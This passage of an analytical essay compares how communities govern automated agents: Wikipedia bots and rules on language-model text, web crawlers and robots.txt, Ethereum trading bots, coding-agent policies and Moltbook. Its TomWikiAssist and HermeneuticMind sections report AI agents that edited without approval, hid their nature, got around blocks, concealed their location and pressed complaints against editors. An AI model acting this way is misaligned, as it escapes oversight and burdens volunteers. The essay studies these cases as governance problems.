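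The Hungarian launch, however, had been somewhat disorderly. Editors from many other sites had arrived and started removing hundreds of links, according to Wikipedia's Wikidata interwiki RFC, an early 2013 proposal to the English edition. The RFC proposed contacting the operators of link bots before the English launch and, as a last resort, blocking bots that they did not update. It also opposed edits that only removed old links, since these would add more than four million edits to the database with no visible benefit.

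On 14 February 2013, Adam Shoreland requested permission for Addbot to make edits of that kind. The bot would check that Wikidata already had an article's links and then delete them from the article. The Approvals Group agreed within two days. Shoreland also got approval from many other editions, and global approval for editions too small to have their own approval process. A central page listed the approvals and showed where and when the bot would run.

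Between 5 and 25 March 2013, Addbot undid 146,614 edits that other bots had made on the English Wikipedia alone. Geiger and Halfaker open their paper with a mock account of this as the worst bot conflict ever recorded, then explain that it was a well-organised clean-up that met no major objections. They also report only 99,694 reverts between bots in English articles for all of 2013, which is hard to reconcile with the Addbot total. The larger number probably includes other kinds of pages, or counts several old edits for each removal.

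After the clean-up, reverts between bots fell in all seven Wikipedia editions studied. In Chinese articles, they fell by 99 percent, from 19,089 in 2013 to 196 in 2016. In English articles, they fell by 87 percent, to 13,245.

The redesign explains this fall much better than a change in norms. All seven communities received Wikidata in 2013, and they are unlikely to have all become more considerate at the same time. The fall was also larger in the Chinese edition, where links between languages accounted for 89 percent of all reverts in the data, than in the English edition, where they accounted for 49 percent. Redirects still needed repairs after 2013, and the English total for 2016 was almost the same as the 13,512 recorded in 2010. But comparing with 2013 exaggerates the effect, because the clean-up added many reverts that year.

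Coordination better explains why the move went smoothly. If the old link bots had kept restoring what Addbot removed, they could have caused a dispute like the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot, but on a vastly larger scale. Goodwill wasn't essential, because administrators could have blocked those bots, but it probably took less work than finding and blocking them one by one. That goodwill may not have come entirely from independent volunteers, since Geiger and Halfaker describe Shoreland as an employee of Wikimedia Deutschland, the association that developed Wikidata. They also consulted him for their study, and an opponent of the clean-up might have described it less favourably.

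The redesign saved a great deal of repeated work, but it may have prevented few actual conflicts, because most of the reverts it ended were routine repairs. Under English Wikipedia's current policy, link bots should add links on Wikidata and may remove links from articles only if Wikidata already has them.

### Bot and operator as one unit

These cases support Geiger and Halfaker's argument that researchers should study a bot and its operator as one unit. Many operators name their bots after themselves, as Cyde did with Cydebot and Xqt with Xqbot. The bot policy also treats a bot's account as an alternative account of its operator.

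CyberBot II's bug and the dispute over Mathbot's links both appear in the page histories as two bots repeatedly undoing each other's edits. In the first case, the developers agreed completely about what their bots should do, and fixing the code was enough. In the Mathbot dispute, both programs worked as intended, and the reverts stopped only after people negotiated. It would be hard to explain from the edits alone why one conflict ended so much sooner than the other.

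The argument is weaker for the period before an operator notices a problem. For thirty months, the developers of Mathbot and FrescoBot did nothing about the clash, and the two programs' code and schedules determined what happened. Tsvetkova and colleagues' method, which analyses only the sequence of reverts, suits such a period fairly well. How much the operator matters therefore depends on how quickly they respond relative to how fast the agent can do damage.

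The individual operator may also be too small a unit of analysis. An administrator, not either bot's operator, made the mistake that caused the dispute between RussBot and Cydebot. Many bots that repair redirects share code from pywikibot, a free toolkit for writing Wikipedia bots. Their compatibility comes partly from the toolkit's developers, who may not run any of those bots.

### What the system costs

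Some of the harm from Wikipedia's bots falls on newcomers, who have no say in how bots are governed. Studies that Geiger and Halfaker cite found that bots fighting spam and vandalism reject some newcomers' first contributions, and that some newcomers do not know whether they are dealing with a person or a program. The bot policy allows bots to remove vandalism automatically if the community accepts their error rate. If a bot wrongly rejected one good edit in a thousand and newcomers made 20,000 good edits a day, it would reject 20 of them daily. Experienced editors may find this acceptable for the sake of a cleaner encyclopedia.

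Complaining is also harder for newcomers. They have to know that the bot has an operator and then write on a public discussion page. Geiger and Halfaker note that newcomers may face hostility there. None of this appears in counts of bots reverting one another. A community's bots could work together without conflict while driving away the people it needs as future editors.

Putting a rule into code can also change the rule. In an essay in the Institute of Network Cultures collection, Geiger borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a speed bump, which slows an ambulance as well as a reckless driver, though a police officer would let the ambulance pass. HagermanBot likewise applied the signature norm to everyone, including people who had good reasons not to sign or did not want a bot to sign for them.

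A rule in code can also be hard to see. Bot operators have complained that editors mistake their bots' work for a feature of Wikipedia's software, and an editor who makes this mistake will not think of contacting an operator. The policy encourages operators to publish their code but does not require it, although operators of bots with administrators' powers must show it to reviewers on request. A bot's task can also change after approval. On the German Wikipedia, a developer extended a bot beyond the task the community had approved, which caused a controversy that editors had to resolve.

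The system also depends on a small number of volunteers. When Geiger and Halfaker wrote in 2017, the English edition had about 1,250 administrators who could block a faulty bot, the German about 200 and the Chinese about 75. Even fewer people maintain the shared code. In an interview in the blog post *pywikipediabot 2000 thursday october 24* (2013), a contributor to pywikibot said that more than 100 people had written code for it but only five were still active. If those five had stopped, each operator would have had to adapt their own bots to changes in Wikipedia's software, and bots that had always repaired redirects in the same way might have begun to repair them differently.

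## Communities that answered the same automation with different rules

Wikipedia's communities are easier to compare by what they let automated programs write, because editors make those decisions in public. Reverts between bots are a poor basis for comparison, since most are routine repairs. Several communities have made different decisions about nearly the same program.

### One bot on three Wikipedias

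*The World's Second Largest Wikipedia Is Written Almost Entirely by One Bot* (Wilson, 2020) describes how a bot called Lsjbot writes encyclopedia articles. Its operator, the Swedish physicist and linguist Sverker Johansson, chooses a subject and finds a database about it. He then writes sentences with gaps, which the bot fills from the database. An article on an animal might begin with its name, type and family. The bot has a few hundred such sentences and, unlike a language model, cannot add anything that is missing from its databases.

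Johansson ran Lsjbot on the Swedish Wikipedia and on two in Philippine languages, Waray and Cebuano. Phiddian (2025) reports in *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot* that the Swedish community agreed to the bot at first. When the edition reached a million articles in June 2013, Lsjbot had written about 454,000 of them. Lsjbot added more than a million articles on places in 2015 and 2016, bringing the edition's total to nearly 3.8 million. Then, as Johansson told Wilson, "opinions shifted", and the bot stopped creating articles there. Many existing articles were short, poorly sourced or out of date. The edition still had about 3.7 million articles in early 2020, but editors deleted so many that fewer than 2.8 million remained by the end of 2021.

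Waray editors could not agree whether a bot should create articles, so Johansson stopped there too. He went further on the Cebuano edition, where Lsjbot had created 5,331,028 of the 5,378,570 articles there, or 99 percent, by early 2020.

| Edition | Creation of articles by Lsjbot | Articles in late 2026 | Active users | Articles per active user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | The community agreed, then changed its mind | 2,630,777 | 4,560 | about 580 |
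| Waray | Editors could not agree, and the operator stopped | 1,267,057 | 80 | about 15,800 |
| Cebuano | The bot wrote nearly the whole edition | 6,116,266 | 245 | about 25,000 |

The last column gives a rough measure of the upkeep. If checking an article takes five minutes, each active user's share would take about 48 hours on the Swedish Wikipedia and about 2,080 hours, a full working year, on the Cebuano one. Irvin Sto. Tomas, a member of the Philippine Wikimedia community, told Phiddian that a small group had worked with Johansson to improve the Cebuano articles, but that there was far more to do than volunteers could manage.

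Lsjbot did not get into edit wars with other bots, so it would look harmless in a count of reverts. But it used up human attention, which is also a shared resource. Whether the articles were worth that attention is debatable. Volunteers found grammatical errors and some factual ones in the Cebuano articles, while Wilson looked at a random sample and thought most were surprisingly well constructed. But few people in the Philippines read them. The Cebuano edition gets tens of thousands of page views a month from the country, compared with more than 100 million for the English one. It has six million articles, so fewer than one in 60 can have been viewed from the Philippines in a given month.

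The same operator used the same method on all three editions, so neither explains why only the Swedish one deleted about a million articles. Bad writing is also an unlikely explanation. Johansson is a native speaker of Swedish but not fluent in Cebuano, and his wife helped him with the Cebuano sentences. If clumsy language had been the main problem, the Cebuano articles would probably have been deleted first.

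Swedish editors may have come to value quality over coverage. But their edition also had almost 19 times as many active users as the Cebuano one, and a community needs people to debate a policy and carry it out. A Cebuano community with the same norms might have kept its articles because it had too few people to sort through them. In 2018 someone proposed deleting the entire Cebuano edition, including the few articles that people had written, but the proposal failed. Swedish editors also changed their minds after several years of living with the bot's articles, so their rule was at least as much a response to the bot's results as a cause of them.

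In the Waray case, disagreement among the editors was enough to make Johansson stop, and Phiddian reports that the debate over Lsjbot was part of his reason for retiring it. The bot has been largely inactive since 2021. His decisions are some evidence that disapproval can restrain an operator without a penalty, although he also had reason to stop because the articles had not attracted the readers and editors he hoped for. The disagreement also protected the bot's existing Waray articles, which stayed.

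One edition's choice can affect its neighbours. Josh Lim, who edits other Philippine editions, described a "race to the bottom" in which editors valued the number of articles over their quality. The Tagalog edition grew to about 80,000 articles during this race. Its editors have since removed about half of them because the short articles took too much work to maintain.

### The Volapük dispute

Wikipedians had already argued about article-writing bots in 2007, over the edition in Volapük, a language invented in the nineteenth century that has 200 speakers by a very optimistic estimate. Sérgio Meira, one of the edition's editors, used a bot to create articles about towns, mainly in France, Italy and the United States. The edition grew from some 5,000 articles in June to more than 110,000 by November. Meira hoped that its sudden size would interest people in the language. He took the idea from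 the English Wikipedia, where a bot had written thousands of articles about American towns from census data.

In September, critics on Wikimedia's central site proposed closing the Volapük edition. A long dispute ended in November with a decision to keep it. A second proposal, to delete everything the bot had written and move the rest to a site for trial editions, failed in January 2008. A proposal made that month to limit bot-made articles in all editions had still not been approved in 2014. The bot made its last edit in April 2008, but most of its articles remained until 2022. The edition now has about 59,000 articles and 47 active contributors.

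The dispute did change how Wikipedians compare editions. The day after the first proposal failed, Meira introduced a ranking based on the length of articles about a fixed list of important subjects. Thousands of short articles about French towns don't raise an edition's place in this ranking. Editors could still run bots, but the ranking removed one of the rewards for using them to create such articles.

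According to Wilson, the English edition's bot policy has prevented bots from writing articles in the vast majority of cases since 2010. This rule suited a time when mass-producing articles required a database and an operator who could write a program.

### Two votes on language models

Language models let anyone produce an article without any of these. In February 2026 the German-language Wikipedia community voted 208 to 108 for a rule against text that a language model has written or edited, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

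Supporters of the AI ban on German-language Wikipedia wanted to keep the site a work by people for people, and they pointed out that models still invent facts. Opponents thought editors should judge the text regardless of how it was produced. heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban* reports that opponents also wanted to require a two-thirds majority for such a far-reaching decision. The proposal passed with 65.8 percent of the 316 votes, three votes short of two-thirds, so it would have failed under the opponents' rule.

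The English community moved in smaller steps. In August 2025 it allowed the quick deletion of articles that a model had evidently produced without human review. A guideline followed on 24 November that editors should not use language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison 2025). On 20 March 2026 editors extended the guideline to existing articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that editors were "being overwhelmed" by reports about language models.

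Accounts of the English vote differ slightly. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* reports a vote of 40 to 2, while an editor commenting in The Signpost gave 45 to 2. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, mentions overwhelming support among more than 40 editors. By any of these counts, far fewer people took part and far fewer objected than in the German vote.

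The table compares the two rules, using The Decoder's account of the German rule and English Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models. The English edition covers discussion pages separately. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the Wiki Education Foundation's review of 2025, it already prohibited generative AI on those pages before the March vote.

| Subject | German edition | English edition |
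|---|---|---|
| Article text | No text that a language model wrote or edited | No use of language models to generate or rewrite content |
| Help with one's own writing | Corrections of spelling and grammar | Suggested copyedits that add no content, after human review |
| Translation from other editions | Allowed after a full check | Allowed under a separate guideline |
| Discussion pages | The same ban applies | A separate rule applies |
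| Evidence needed | Blocks only when the evidence is very clear | More than writing style needed for sanctions |

In February The Decoder contrasted the German ban with a softer English approach, but the difference lasted less than five weeks. The two communities reached similar rules by different procedures, which suggests that a shared problem, text that takes little effort to produce but a lot to check, influenced them more than any difference in their norms. The English editors also tightened their wording. On 22 March the guideline let people use a model to suggest "refinements" to their writing. By 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted it, the wording had changed to "basic copyedits".

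Some experimental evidence supports treating copyediting differently from content. Bayer's *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement* summarises a trial in which 36 audiology students in Brazil edited Wikipedia, half of them with ChatGPT. Experts rated 15 texts from each group without knowing which group they came from. On a four-point scale, language scores rose by 0.68 points with ChatGPT and 0.28 without it, but scores for content and references did not differ significantly. A trial this small could easily miss rare but serious faults. If one in 20 assisted texts contained an invented source, a sample of 15 would have a 46 percent chance of including no such text.

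Other communities have chosen to use the technology. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* describes WikiVault, a popular tool that has helped Korean editors translate and write articles since April 2025. An editor of the Wikipedia in Kannada, a language of southern India, also recommends writing articles with AI, as long as people check the facts. The Greenlandic Wikipedia had few people who could do such checking. It increasingly filled with faulty machine translations until its administrator, who was not a native speaker, put the edition's future up for discussion. It has since shut down.

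The Korean edition had enough editors who could read what the tool produced, so these cases don't show that permissive rules alone explain its success or the Greenlandic edition's failure. A strict rule might not have saved the Greenlandic edition, because somebody would still have had to recognise bad Greenlandic and remove it.

### From rules to enforcement

A vote against generated text does not show that less of it gets into articles. Critics of the German ban said it was unenforceable without reliable ways of detecting violations. For a similar reason, a proposal that Bayer reviews would instead have editors label how they used AI. Commenters replied that Wikipedia also forbids undisclosed paid promotion, which it can't completely stop either. An imperfect rule can still discourage people who would rather not break it, and it lets others remove the text without arguing the case each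 time.

The effect is hard to measure. One study found that AI had helped to write about 5 percent of 3,000 new English articles from August 2024, before either rule existed. A lower share today could mean that people use models less, or that model-written text has become harder to recognise. Counting deletions wouldn't settle the question, because they increase both when people break a rule more often and when others enforce it better. Comparing languages is harder still, because a detector may make more mistakes in German than in English.

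Wikipedia's visual editor now warns people who paste text that carries traces of a major chatbot. The warning became standard on the English edition on 24 September 2026 and on all others on 8 October. This staggered release may offer a cleaner test of the software's effect, because each community's rules presumably stayed much the same during the two weeks between. Researchers could check whether such pasting declined first on the English edition. To measure the effect of the rules, they would need a similar gap between rule changes.

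Both communities also depend on volunteers to remove generated articles. The Decoder reports that the English project for this work has more than 200 registered volunteers, and Wikimedia Deutschland describes a similar German project. A model can write a paragraph in seconds, while a volunteer may need half an hour to check whether its sources support it.

By June 2026 the English edition had a rule that partly reverses this. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, once editors have established that someone has a history of using AI, they may undo a series of that person's edits without reviewing each one. The guideline applies to people who are blocked or have nearly stopped editing, and the edits must match the timing and pattern of those that were very likely AI-generated. If the person is the only significant author of an article, an editor can mark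 it for deletion. If no one removes the mark within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions are met and deletes the article.

Anyone may restore the text, but they must first check it and its sources and take responsibility for it, so the work of checking falls on whoever wants to keep it. Suppose someone has added 200 passages, and each takes 20 minutes to check but one minute to undo. Checking them all would take about 67 hours, while undoing them all would take a little over three. But if a quarter of the passages were sound, Wikipedia would lose 50 good ones until somebody restored them.

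Wrong accusations are a bigger danger than lost paragraphs, because some people naturally write like a language model, as the March guideline acknowledges. The requirement to link to a public discussion of the evidence offers some protection, but it would offer less in an edition controlled by a small group, as the Croatian one was.

### TomWikiAssist

The English Wikipedia community was still debating language models when an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began to edit. It ran on Anthropic's language model Claude, with software called OpenClaw that let it act without step-by-step instructions. In early March 2026 it edited pages about AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several articles, including one on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent also listed articles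 on two methods for making AI safer.

Volunteers review every new article on the English Wikipedia, and on 6 March they flagged TomWikiAssist's writing as AI-generated. The agent disclosed what it was only after that, and added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its sources. An administrator blocked the account for running as an unapproved bot. Editors also tried to stop the agent by technical means, which worked once and later failed.

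A blocked account can usually still write on its own discussion page. When the administrator asked there what the agent was for, it replied at length and gave its operator's full name. It then posted a complaint about the editors' conduct. According to The Wikipedian, the complaint cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and objected to the attempt to stop the agent and to questions about who ran it. The agent could not file the complaint formally, so it asked uninvolved editors to file it. Administrators then also removed its access to the discussion page.

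In *The Interrogation* (2026), a post on its blog, TomWikiAssist accepted the block as fair but objected to the questioning. It also posted about the affair on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. These posts are weak evidence of what an agent does on its own initiative, because TomWikiAssist's operator, Bryan Jacobs, "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026). The agent's account is not fully reliable either. It described weeks of editing before anyone objected, whereas The Wikipedian dates the agent's first edits to the first week of March.

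Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial company, said he had thought Wikipedia lacked important material and that the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an overreaction. According to the agent, he told it to edit Wikipedia, and it chose the articles and made the changes without his approval.

Mathbot's critics could argue with its developer, but the editors here mostly dealt with the agent. It could answer every question with almost no effort, while each answer took up volunteers' time. Jacobs had little standing in the community to lose, so his felt cost of breaking its norms, as the request game defines it, was probably close to zero.

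### Why approval rules miss slow, undeclared agents

Wikipedia's older approval process gave administrators grounds for blocking TomWikiAssist but did not help them find it. The process's safeguards, such as the trial, begin only after an operator asks for permission, which an outsider may never do.

The speed limit doesn't help much either. Twenty edits a minute would allow 28,800 a day. An agent that made 30 edits a day would make 900 in a month and look like an enthusiastic volunteer. The blog post described TomWikiAssist as "editing at scale", but according to The Wikipedian it worked at a human pace. Some editors argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" covered such agents. Even if they were right, editors can apply the rule only after someone has recognised the agent.

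TomWikiAssist was easy to find because it created new articles, which volunteers routinely check. They check changes to existing pages less systematically. If a reader had a 2 percent chance of recognising each generated edit to an existing page, someone would notice the account after an average of 50 edits and have to decide what to do about all of them. The guideline on presumptive removal is useful here because it lets volunteers deal with the whole series after one investigation.

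Approval also identifies who is responsible for a bot, because an approved bot's page links to its operator's account. TomWikiAssist had no such link, so editors had to ask it who ran it. Its answer was a problem because Wikipedia forbids people to reveal one another's identities, and an agent might give a false name. One editor pointed out that a person pretending to be an agent would have to be treated the same way.

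The March guideline avoids some of these problems by regulating generated text, regardless of whether a person or an agent added it, or how quickly. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline and had blocked TomWikiAssist as an administrator, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". The German rule goes further and bans AI tools that make edits without a person reviewing each one, at any speed.

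Neither of the new rules gives the operator of an article-writing agent a reason to declare it. Under the bot policy, an honest operator could get permission by declaring the agent, but under the new rules, disclosing that an agent wrote a paragraph mostly helps others remove it. According to the labelling proposal that Bayer reviews, editors already hide their use of tools to avoid blame for the tools' mistakes. On 19 March, a day before the English vote, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used connections that concealed where it was running. It lost its account, as TomWikiAssist had.

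## Agent ecosystems whose operators are rivals or strangers

Wikipedia's editors can appeal to a shared goal when a bot misbehaves, but many other agents belong to operators who compete for the same money or have never heard of one another. Researchers have studied four ecosystems of this kind: web crawlers, trading bots on the Ethereum network, coding agents in open-source software, and the agents on Moltbook.

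### Web crawlers and robots.txt

A crawler is a program that downloads large numbers of web pages, for example to build a search engine or train a language model. It uses the bandwidth and server time of every site it visits, and the site's owner pays for both. Since 1994, owners have used a text file called robots.txt to say which pages crawlers may download. An owner can address one crawler by name or all of them, put parts of the site off limits, and ask for a minimum pause between requests.

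A robots.txt file can't stop a download, so it works only as a norm. A crawler's operator can ignore the file, never read it, or give the crawler the name of one that the file allows. To enforce the rules, a site owner has to block network addresses, which operators can change, or make visitors pass a test, which also annoys people. Wikipedia restrains bots by blocking their accounts from editing, but this doesn't work on crawlers because they can read pages without an account.

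Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how well bots obey robots.txt by putting four versions of the file on one busy site at their university in early 2025, each for two weeks. The first restricted almost nothing. The second set a 30-second pause between requests, the third opened only one section of the site to most bots, and the fourth banned most bots from everything. The table shows the share of pauses or page requests that complied, for some types of bot.

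| Type of bot | 30-second pause | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Ordinary search crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Crawlers that analyse search rankings | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Browsers run by scripts | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Across all types, average compliance fell from 62 percent for the pause to 26 percent for the full ban. The first figure overstates the bots' obedience, because many were already pausing that long before the request and a visitor that made only one request counted as compliant. The second may understate it, because the researchers left out bots with fewer than five requests under any version, and some of those may have obeyed by staying away.

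The rows also depend heavily on a few busy bots. The figures for AI assistants are identical to those for OpenAI's ChatGPT-User alone. Among AI search crawlers, Amazon's complied fully with the ban, while Apple's complied in 4 percent of its requests.

Some bots probably disobeyed the rules because they hadn't read them. During the full ban, 15 of 47 bots never opened the file. Fewer than 40 percent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked such files at least once a week, so two weeks may have been too short for them to detect a change.

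Operators' public promises predicted their bots' behaviour fairly well. Of the 28 named bots that Kim and colleagues list, 18 have operators who promise to respect robots.txt. Eleven of those 18 scored above 90 percent under the full ban, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. None of the ten bots without such a promise scored above 38 percent. The promises may not have caused the compliance, since companies that already intend to comply lose little by saying so. Companies may also comply because they fear lawsuits. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites an argument that violating robots.txt can have legal as well as ethical consequences.

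A few operators cause a disproportionate share of the load on sites. On the university's 36 websites, bots that gave recognisable names accounted for 42 percent of visits and 27 percent of the data downloaded. One Chinese search crawler, YisouSpider, took about half of the data those bots downloaded. Kim and colleagues also cite reports that AI companies' crawlers had knocked other sites offline with thousands of download requests. Wikimedia's sites are open to the same kind of bulk downloading, although it offers ready-made copies of Wikipedia that would reduce the load on its servers.

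Site owners have responded with stricter robots.txt files. Studies summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that restrictions on AI crawlers rose rapidly in 2023 and 2024, and applied to OpenAI's crawlers more often than to other developers'. But a full ban excludes only crawlers that identify themselves and comply, which gives operators a reason to hide their crawlers' identity. More selective permissions may weaken that reason. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, has introduced a robots.txt line in which owners can state separate preferences for search, use in AI answers and AI training.

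### Bidding wars on Ethereum

Ethereum is a public network that records payments and runs small programs, including exchanges for digital tokens. It groups transactions into blocks of limited size. The network measures computation in units called gas, and each sender offers a price per unit. Until 2022, computers called miners assembled the blocks and usually put the highest offers first.

The order in which bots reach a mispriced offer matters because the first takes the profit and every later attempt fails. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) describes one such contest from November 2018. Somebody had offered to buy tokens at ten times the market rate, probably by mistake. A bot could buy the tokens elsewhere and sell them to that person for a gain of 0.79 ether, the network's currency, then worth $267.

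Two bots made 85 bids for this prize in less than 14 seconds, starting at about 25 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas. The winning bid was 134.02 gwei and cost its sender about $5. The loser's bid of 133.76 gwei also went into the block, because miners collect fees even on failed transactions. It bought nothing, but cost about $1.50 and used 30 percent as much gas as the winning trade. The bots kept bidding for more than eight seconds after the winning bid. If the winner's last bid had gone through with the same gas use, it would have cost 0.87 ether, more than the prize.

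The shared resources here are space in Ethereum's blocks and the capacity of the network that relays the bids. Ethereum's software enforced rules about fees and transaction order, but there was no effective norm against outbidding people or exploiting their mistakes. People who had lost money through typing errors left public comments begging one bot's operator to return it.

Bots that won contested prizes kept most of the money on average, and Daian and colleagues suspect that rivals had learned to hold their bids down without any agreement. As with pricing programs that learn not to undercut one another, the bots' cooperation came at the expense of a third party, in this case the miners.

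A sealed auction can remove the failed bids without changing anyone's motives. Suppose five bots want a prize worth 100, and a failed attempt uses 30 percent as much gas as a successful one. Under open bidding, all five have offered about 40 by the time the block closes. The winner pays 40 and each loser pays 12. If the bots instead bid privately and only the best bid enters the block, losers pay nothing, so the bots can afford to bid more, say 80.

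| | Open bidding | Sealed bids |
|---|---|---|
| Winner pays | 40 | 80 |
| Four losers pay in total | 48 | 0 |
| The five bots keep in total | 12 | 20 |
| Room used, measured in successful trades | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The bots still pursue profit as aggressively as before, but failed bids no longer fill more than half the space the bots use. The miner collects 80 instead of 88 but can sell the freed space to others. If competition pushed the sealed bids close to 100, the miner would get nearly the whole prize.

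Flashbots, a research and development organisation, introduced an auction of this kind, and it was widely used in 2021. A bot that used it paid a miner only if its trade succeeded. Flashbots had estimated that ending such inefficient competition would increase the amount Ethereum could process by at least 2.4 percent. Gas prices are a poor test of the auction's effect. They fell sharply in April 2021 but rose again from September, according to *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022). *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, reporting that losing bids now mostly stay out of Ethereum's blocks.

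After Ethereum replaced miners with validators in September 2022, the bidding moved to a smaller group of companies. Validators usually don't assemble blocks themselves. Specialised builders collect the bots' bids, put together whole blocks and offer them to the validator, who takes the one that pays most.

In late 2022 no builder had more than a fifth of this market, but by September 2024 two builders together had 87.7 percent, according to *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026). One reason is that some traders send their transactions to only one builder. A builder needs these exclusive transactions to make money, but can attract them only once it has a large market share. By December 2025 a newcomer, BuilderNet, had taken the place of one of the two builders, but the market remained concentrated.

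Before the change, the largest group of miners had a share of 28.6 percent. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) measures concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index was 3,186 for builders between January 2024 and April 2025, about 2.5 times its level for miners. The auction saved space in the blocks but did not prevent a few companies from gaining control over what goes into them.

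### The same waste on cheaper networks

Failed attempts became common again on rollups, which are cheaper, faster networks built on Ethereum. On the rollups Base and Optimism, speculative trading bots used more than half of all gas in early 2025. Wang and colleagues report that only 6 to 12 percent of the bots' attempts led to a trade, and that the bots paid less than a quarter of total fees. The companies that index Base's transactions bore some of the cost, and several announced they would end free access to their data.

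Flashbots' *MEV and the limits of scaling* gives several reasons why trading bots send many speculative transactions on some blockchain networks. A transaction can search for a profitable trade while it runs. Bots cannot see other people's transactions in advance, so they have to guess, and failed guesses cost very little. These networks also lack an efficient auction for the order of trades. Some rollups let bots pay extra for an earlier place, but *When Priority Fails* (2025) finds that bots rarely do so and compete on speed instead.

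In the model by Wang and colleagues, low fees lead to many attempts because new attempts remain profitable until their total cost equals the total value of the prizes. If prizes are worth $1,000 a day, bots will make about 100,000 attempts a day at one cent each, or 50,000 at two cents each. Expanding the network without raising fees can therefore attract more attempts. Between March 2024 and June 2025, speculative use of Base grew 184-fold, while other use grew about 11-fold.

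Base tried two remedies. In June 2025 it cut the amount of gas it aimed to process, and speculative use fell by 34 percent over the next 30 days, but other use fell by 24 percent. It also introduced a minimum gas price and raised it in steps. Speculative use fell by 28 percent between October 2025 and February 2026, though other changes may have contributed.

Bots with the same goal waste little block space on Ethereum itself and a great deal on Base. The networks differ in speed and in the information available to bots, so this is not a controlled experiment, but platform design explains the difference much better than the operators' values do.

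### Open-source projects and coding agents

Open-source projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, called pull requests. A maintainer, often a volunteer, reads each proposal before accepting it, so the shared resource is maintainers' attention. Coding agents have made proposals much easier to write. Studies cited by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* found that in early 2026, about 30 percent of projects on GitHub, a large code-hosting site, and 76 percent of new projects there showed signs of using such agents. Maintainers complained of an endless stream of AI-written proposals and bug reports that looked plausible but were worthless.

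Many projects responded by writing rules. The researchers traced 92 separate AI policy files, of which 8 dated from 2025 and 84 from 2026. They also classified 281 policies, including 245 they found by searching the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and 36 from other well-known projects and organisations.

| Rule | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| AI allowed or encouraged for code contributions | 83.3% |
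| AI forbidden for code contributions | 14.9% |
| A high level of human involvement required | 67.3% |
| Disclosure of AI use required | 48.8% |
| Human contributor accountable for the work | 43.4% |
| AI forbidden in communication | 27.8% |

Most projects with a policy accept AI-written code if a person has checked it. The ban on AI in communication also lets a maintainer discuss a problem with the person responsible, whereas Wikipedia's editors had to question the agent TomWikiAssist itself.

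Software projects have conflicting rules on how to disclose AI assistance. The maintainers of Apache Kafka, a widely used data system, suggest labelling AI-assisted changes with "Co-Authored-By" or a similar tag. The maintainers of RustPython, a version of the Python programming language, tell contributors to use "Assisted-by" and forbid "Co-authored-by". A contributor who follows one project's rules can therefore unintentionally break the other's. A common label would solve this problem, just as a common link format would have solved it for Mathbot and FrescoBot.

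Of the 188 countermeasures in the projects' policies, 26 were bans on fully autonomous agents. A few name OpenClaw, the software that TomWikiAssist ran on. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, requires such agents to stop and remove the project from their list of targets. Like robots.txt, this works only if the agent reads the policy and follows it.

Maintainers have a stronger position than website owners because a proposal changes nothing until they accept it. Their most common countermeasure is to close poor proposals with little or no review. Some also ban repeat offenders. The maintainers of Ghostty, a program for typing commands, keep a public list of people who have submitted bad AI-written work. Anyone on the list can no longer contribute, and other projects may use it too, so an operator's bad reputation can follow them to other projects.

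Such measures can also keep out useful strangers. The maintainers of PocketBase, a database program, temporarily accepted proposals only from existing collaborators. The maintainers of Mypy, a tool for checking Python code, have a narrower rule under which they close new contributors' proposals if a model mostly wrote them with little human input.

No good measurement yet shows whether the rules save reviewers time. Hora and colleagues studied what projects require but did not count the poor proposals that projects received before and after adopting the rules. Half of the 92 policy files have changed at least once, and several of the changes that came with an explanation tightened quality controls, which suggests that the first versions were not enough. An earlier version of the study found that 78 percent of 118 policies permitted AI, compared with 83 percent in the later version. Because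 the earlier sample was smaller, the rise is weak evidence that projects are becoming more permissive.

### Moltbook and its absent operators

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. An OpenClaw agent that joins regularly downloads a checklist from the site and works through it, looking at recent posts and perhaps commenting or posting. The shared resource is the agents' attention to one another's posts. On 5 February the site shortened the time between visits from a few hours to 30 minutes. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that posts then multiplied and the share that received any comment fell from 90 to 32 percent.

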